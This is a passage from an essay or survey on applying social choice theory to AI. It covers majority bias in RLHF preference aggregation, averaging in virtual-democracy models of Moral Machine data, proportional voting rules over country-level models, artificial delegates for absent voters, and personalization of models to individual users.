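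| 40% | one caveat | many caveats | direct |

If the developer uses majority choices, the direct response ranks first because it beats each of the others by 60 to 40. If the developer uses every individual choice, the response with one caveat ranks first. It beats the response with many caveats every time and the direct response 40% of the time, so its Borda score is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the direct response. Reducing individual choices to majority choices therefore makes training favour the majority's preference over the compromise, even though the step looks like tidying up the data.

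The last step of training can make a model almost always give the answer that a modest majority prefers. In the standard method, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(β × *r*), where *r* is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a model is at first equally likely to give a direct or a cautious answer, and 60% of annotators prefer the direct one. The two scores then differ by ln(60/40), so the odds of a direct answer become 1.5^β to 1. The model gives the direct answer 60% of the time if β is 1, 88% if it is 5 and 98% if it is 10. When β is 1, the result is the same as a random ballot in every conversation.

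Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues tried to measure the harm to minorities in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026). They simulated three groups of 20 raters, one preferring concise responses, one detailed and one technical. They trained one reward model on all the comparisons, then sorted the comparisons into three clusters and trained a separate reward model on each. The table shows how often the models predicted each group's choices correctly.

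| Group, as the study labels it | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First minority | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second minority | 40.3% | 73.1% |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But this is weak evidence of majority bias, because the simulation's three groups were of equal size, although the study calls one of them the majority. The single model was also right only 46.9% of the time overall, which is worse than guessing. Gopinadh and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled setting limits how far the results generalize.

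A developer who wants to use a proportional rule also has to keep a record of who made each choice. Most of the methods Halpern and colleagues survey use only the share of annotators who prefer one response to another. Like the tallies in Anscombe's paradox, these shares don't show whether the same people lose each time.

Other methods skip the scores and look for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats in majority comparisons. When majorities form a cycle, the model varies its answers. But if one response beats all the others, the model always gives that response, even if 40% of people prefer a different one.

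### Models that vote

Some AI systems have to decide too many cases, or decide them too quickly, for people to vote on each one. Virtual democracy replaces the voters with models of their preferences. Researchers ask people to compare sample cases, fit models to their answers and use the votes the models predict to decide new cases. Chandak and colleagues list prototypes for self-driving cars, kidney exchanges and the allocation of food donations.

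*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Noothigattu and colleagues, used data from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors 13 dilemmas per session in which a self-driving car must harm one group of people or another. The data included about 18 million comparisons made by 1.3 million people. Running a separate model of each person's preferences for every case would take extremely long, so the researchers averaged the models into one.

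Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, object that averaging gives minorities less than their share. Their model represents a person's preferences as a list of weights, one for each feature of a case, such as the age of the people at risk. With two features, the weights can be drawn as an arrow. Everyone in the majority has the same arrow and everyone in the minority has another, and the groups disagree more often when the angle between the two is wider. The average arrow decides every case. The table, calculated from their model, shows the percentage of disputed cases that the minority wins.

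| Cases on which the groups disagree | Minority of 40% | Minority of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 39% | 18% |
| Half | 37% | 16% |
| Two thirds | 34% | 12% |
| Five sixths | 26% | 6% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

The shortfall grows with disagreement because opposing arrows cancel. If the arrows point in exactly opposite directions, their average, weighted 60% to 40%, points the majority's way, so the majority wins every case. With any less disagreement, the minority does better than it would if the models voted on each case by majority rule, where it would win no disputes.

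Averaging also gives groups a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the majority's arrow points east and the minority's north, so that they disagree on half the cases. If the 60% report an arrow with a southward component of two thirds, they cancel the northward pull of the 40%, since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The average then points due east, and the majority wins every dispute instead of 63% of them. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever each group's report is the best reply to the other's. When the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed, no such stable pair of reports exists.

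They also consider taking the median of each weight instead of the mean, but this gives the majority every disputed case even when everyone is honest. Random ballot avoids both the shortfall and the exaggeration, but they doubt it suits decisions as grave as the ethics of self-driving cars.

### A vote among 197 countries

Chandak and colleagues tested another remedy: keeping the models separate and combining their votes with proportional rules. Thirteen comparisons are too few to model one person accurately, so they fitted one model to each of the 197 countries with more than 100 responses and treated each country as a voter. For comparison, they trained a single combined model on 100 responses from every country.

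They then created 100 rounds with 100 options each. The country models usually ranked randomly drawn options similarly, so the researchers generated options on which the models disagreed strongly. In each round, each country approved only the option its model ranked highest, so approval voting amounted to plurality rule. The combined model chose the option it scored highest.

The combined model and approval voting made the same decision in 84% of rounds, and their average satisfaction, 25th percentile and Gini coefficient were almost identical. The five proportional rules (PAV, Sequential Phragmén, Equal Shares, Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus) agreed with them less often, and produced a much lower Gini coefficient and higher satisfaction at the 25th percentile. The combined model was trained on equal numbers of responses from every country, but it leaned towards the most common view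 instead of blending the countries' views in rough proportion.

Chandak and colleagues call this a small experiment and a possible starting point for further research. They caution that it does not show such models are ready for use or can automate moral reasoning, which would require more rigorous testing and ethical consideration.

There are other reasons for caution. The voters are models, so a voter counts as satisfied when a decision matches a prediction about a country. Each country counts once, whatever its population, and a country's model doesn't represent its minorities separately. Because the researchers chose options that divide the models, the results don't show how much a proportional rule would change in ordinary cases. Sharing out decisions about whom a car should endanger is also open to Dworkin's objection to checkerboard laws, since the car could treat two pedestrians in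 the same position differently.

### Choosing responses to train on

Proportional shares are easier to defend for choices that rarely raise a question of principle, such as whether a chatbot's answers are concise or detailed. Hazon and colleagues consider a developer who asks annotators to rank several responses to each prompt and then selects one response per prompt as a target for further training. In their example, half of the annotators prefer concise responses, a third prefer detailed ones and a sixth prefer cautious ones. A proportional selection for 600 prompts would contain 300 concise, 200 detailed and 100 cautious responses instead of 600 concise ones.

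Each prompt is a separate question, so here the developer has many decisions to share out. A developer who collects all the rankings before selecting any responses can also use an offline rule. Hazon and colleagues show that a rule can satisfy PJR exactly, even if annotators differ in how many responses they find acceptable, as long as no prompt has more than three different first choices.

These guarantees cover the selected responses, not the model trained on them. A model trained on the mixture might learn which prompts call for detail, or it might give every user a concise answer half the time, whatever that user prefers. Further training that strongly optimizes for high scores could then remove the variety. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a paper on disagreement among annotators, similarly argues that even training methods that take diversity into account can reduce several acceptable answers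 to one. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), developers have not yet applied social choice methods to broadly available models, and there are limits to how pluralistic any single model can be.

### Delegates for absent members

Models can also vote alongside people. Under Sequential Phragmén and Perpetual Consensus, an absent member's blank ballot has the same effect as free-riding, and the member returns with more influence than people who attended every meeting.

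*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* proposes giving each absent member a software delegate that predicts the member's ballot from past ballots and votes on their behalf. The researchers ran 100 simulations in which a majority of 14 and a minority of 6 decided 50 questions with five options each. Absence did the most damage under Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota, where it made influence more unequal and dry spells longer. Delegates largely repaired this unless members missed more than half the votes, which left the delegates too few ballots to learn from. Under approval voting, absence sometimes helped the minority, probably because many members of the majority happened to be away at once.

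The simulation favoured the delegates because its members judged options by adding up weighted features, with a little random error, as the delegates' model assumed. The researchers also acknowledge that real people change their minds and influence one another. A delegate trained on last year's ballots cannot account for an argument at the meeting that would have changed its member's mind. The test of whether delegates distort decisions was also lenient, since it counted a decision as preserved if it matched either the result with everyone present or the result without the absent members.

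### A different answer for each user

Gârbacea proposes adapting the model to each user instead of looking for one answer for everyone. Such a model can satisfy everyone by giving caveats to the 40% of users who want them and direct answers to the rest. A direct default satisfies 60% of users, and using random ballot in every conversation would satisfy 52%. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% for personalized models over non-personalized ones on LaMP, a set of test tasks for personalization. Developers can personalize a model by supplying a user's history with each prompt or by adjusting a small part of the model for each user.

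Personalization is the best solution when an answer affects only the person who asked for it, but it has risks. Gârbacea lists filter bubbles, models that lock users into their existing values, and psychological manipulation, and proposes personalization within safety limits that apply to everyone. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should be aligned with, goes further and argues that developers should put a minimum set of non-negotiable objectives first, even though this rules out a vast range of preferences people actually have. Either way, someone has to set the limits. That is again a single question with one answer for everyone, and people who disagree with the limits lose every time they run into them.

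Personalization also cannot settle decisions whose results people share. Teh imagines an AI assistant that plans a week of activities for a group, using ballots that may come from learned models of the participants' preferences. If it picks the most popular activity every day, the same majority may win all week and leave some participants with nothing they enjoy. The assistant could give each person a separate programme, but then they would no longer spend the week together. If it instead plans the seven days as a whole, it can give each part of the group some days it likes.
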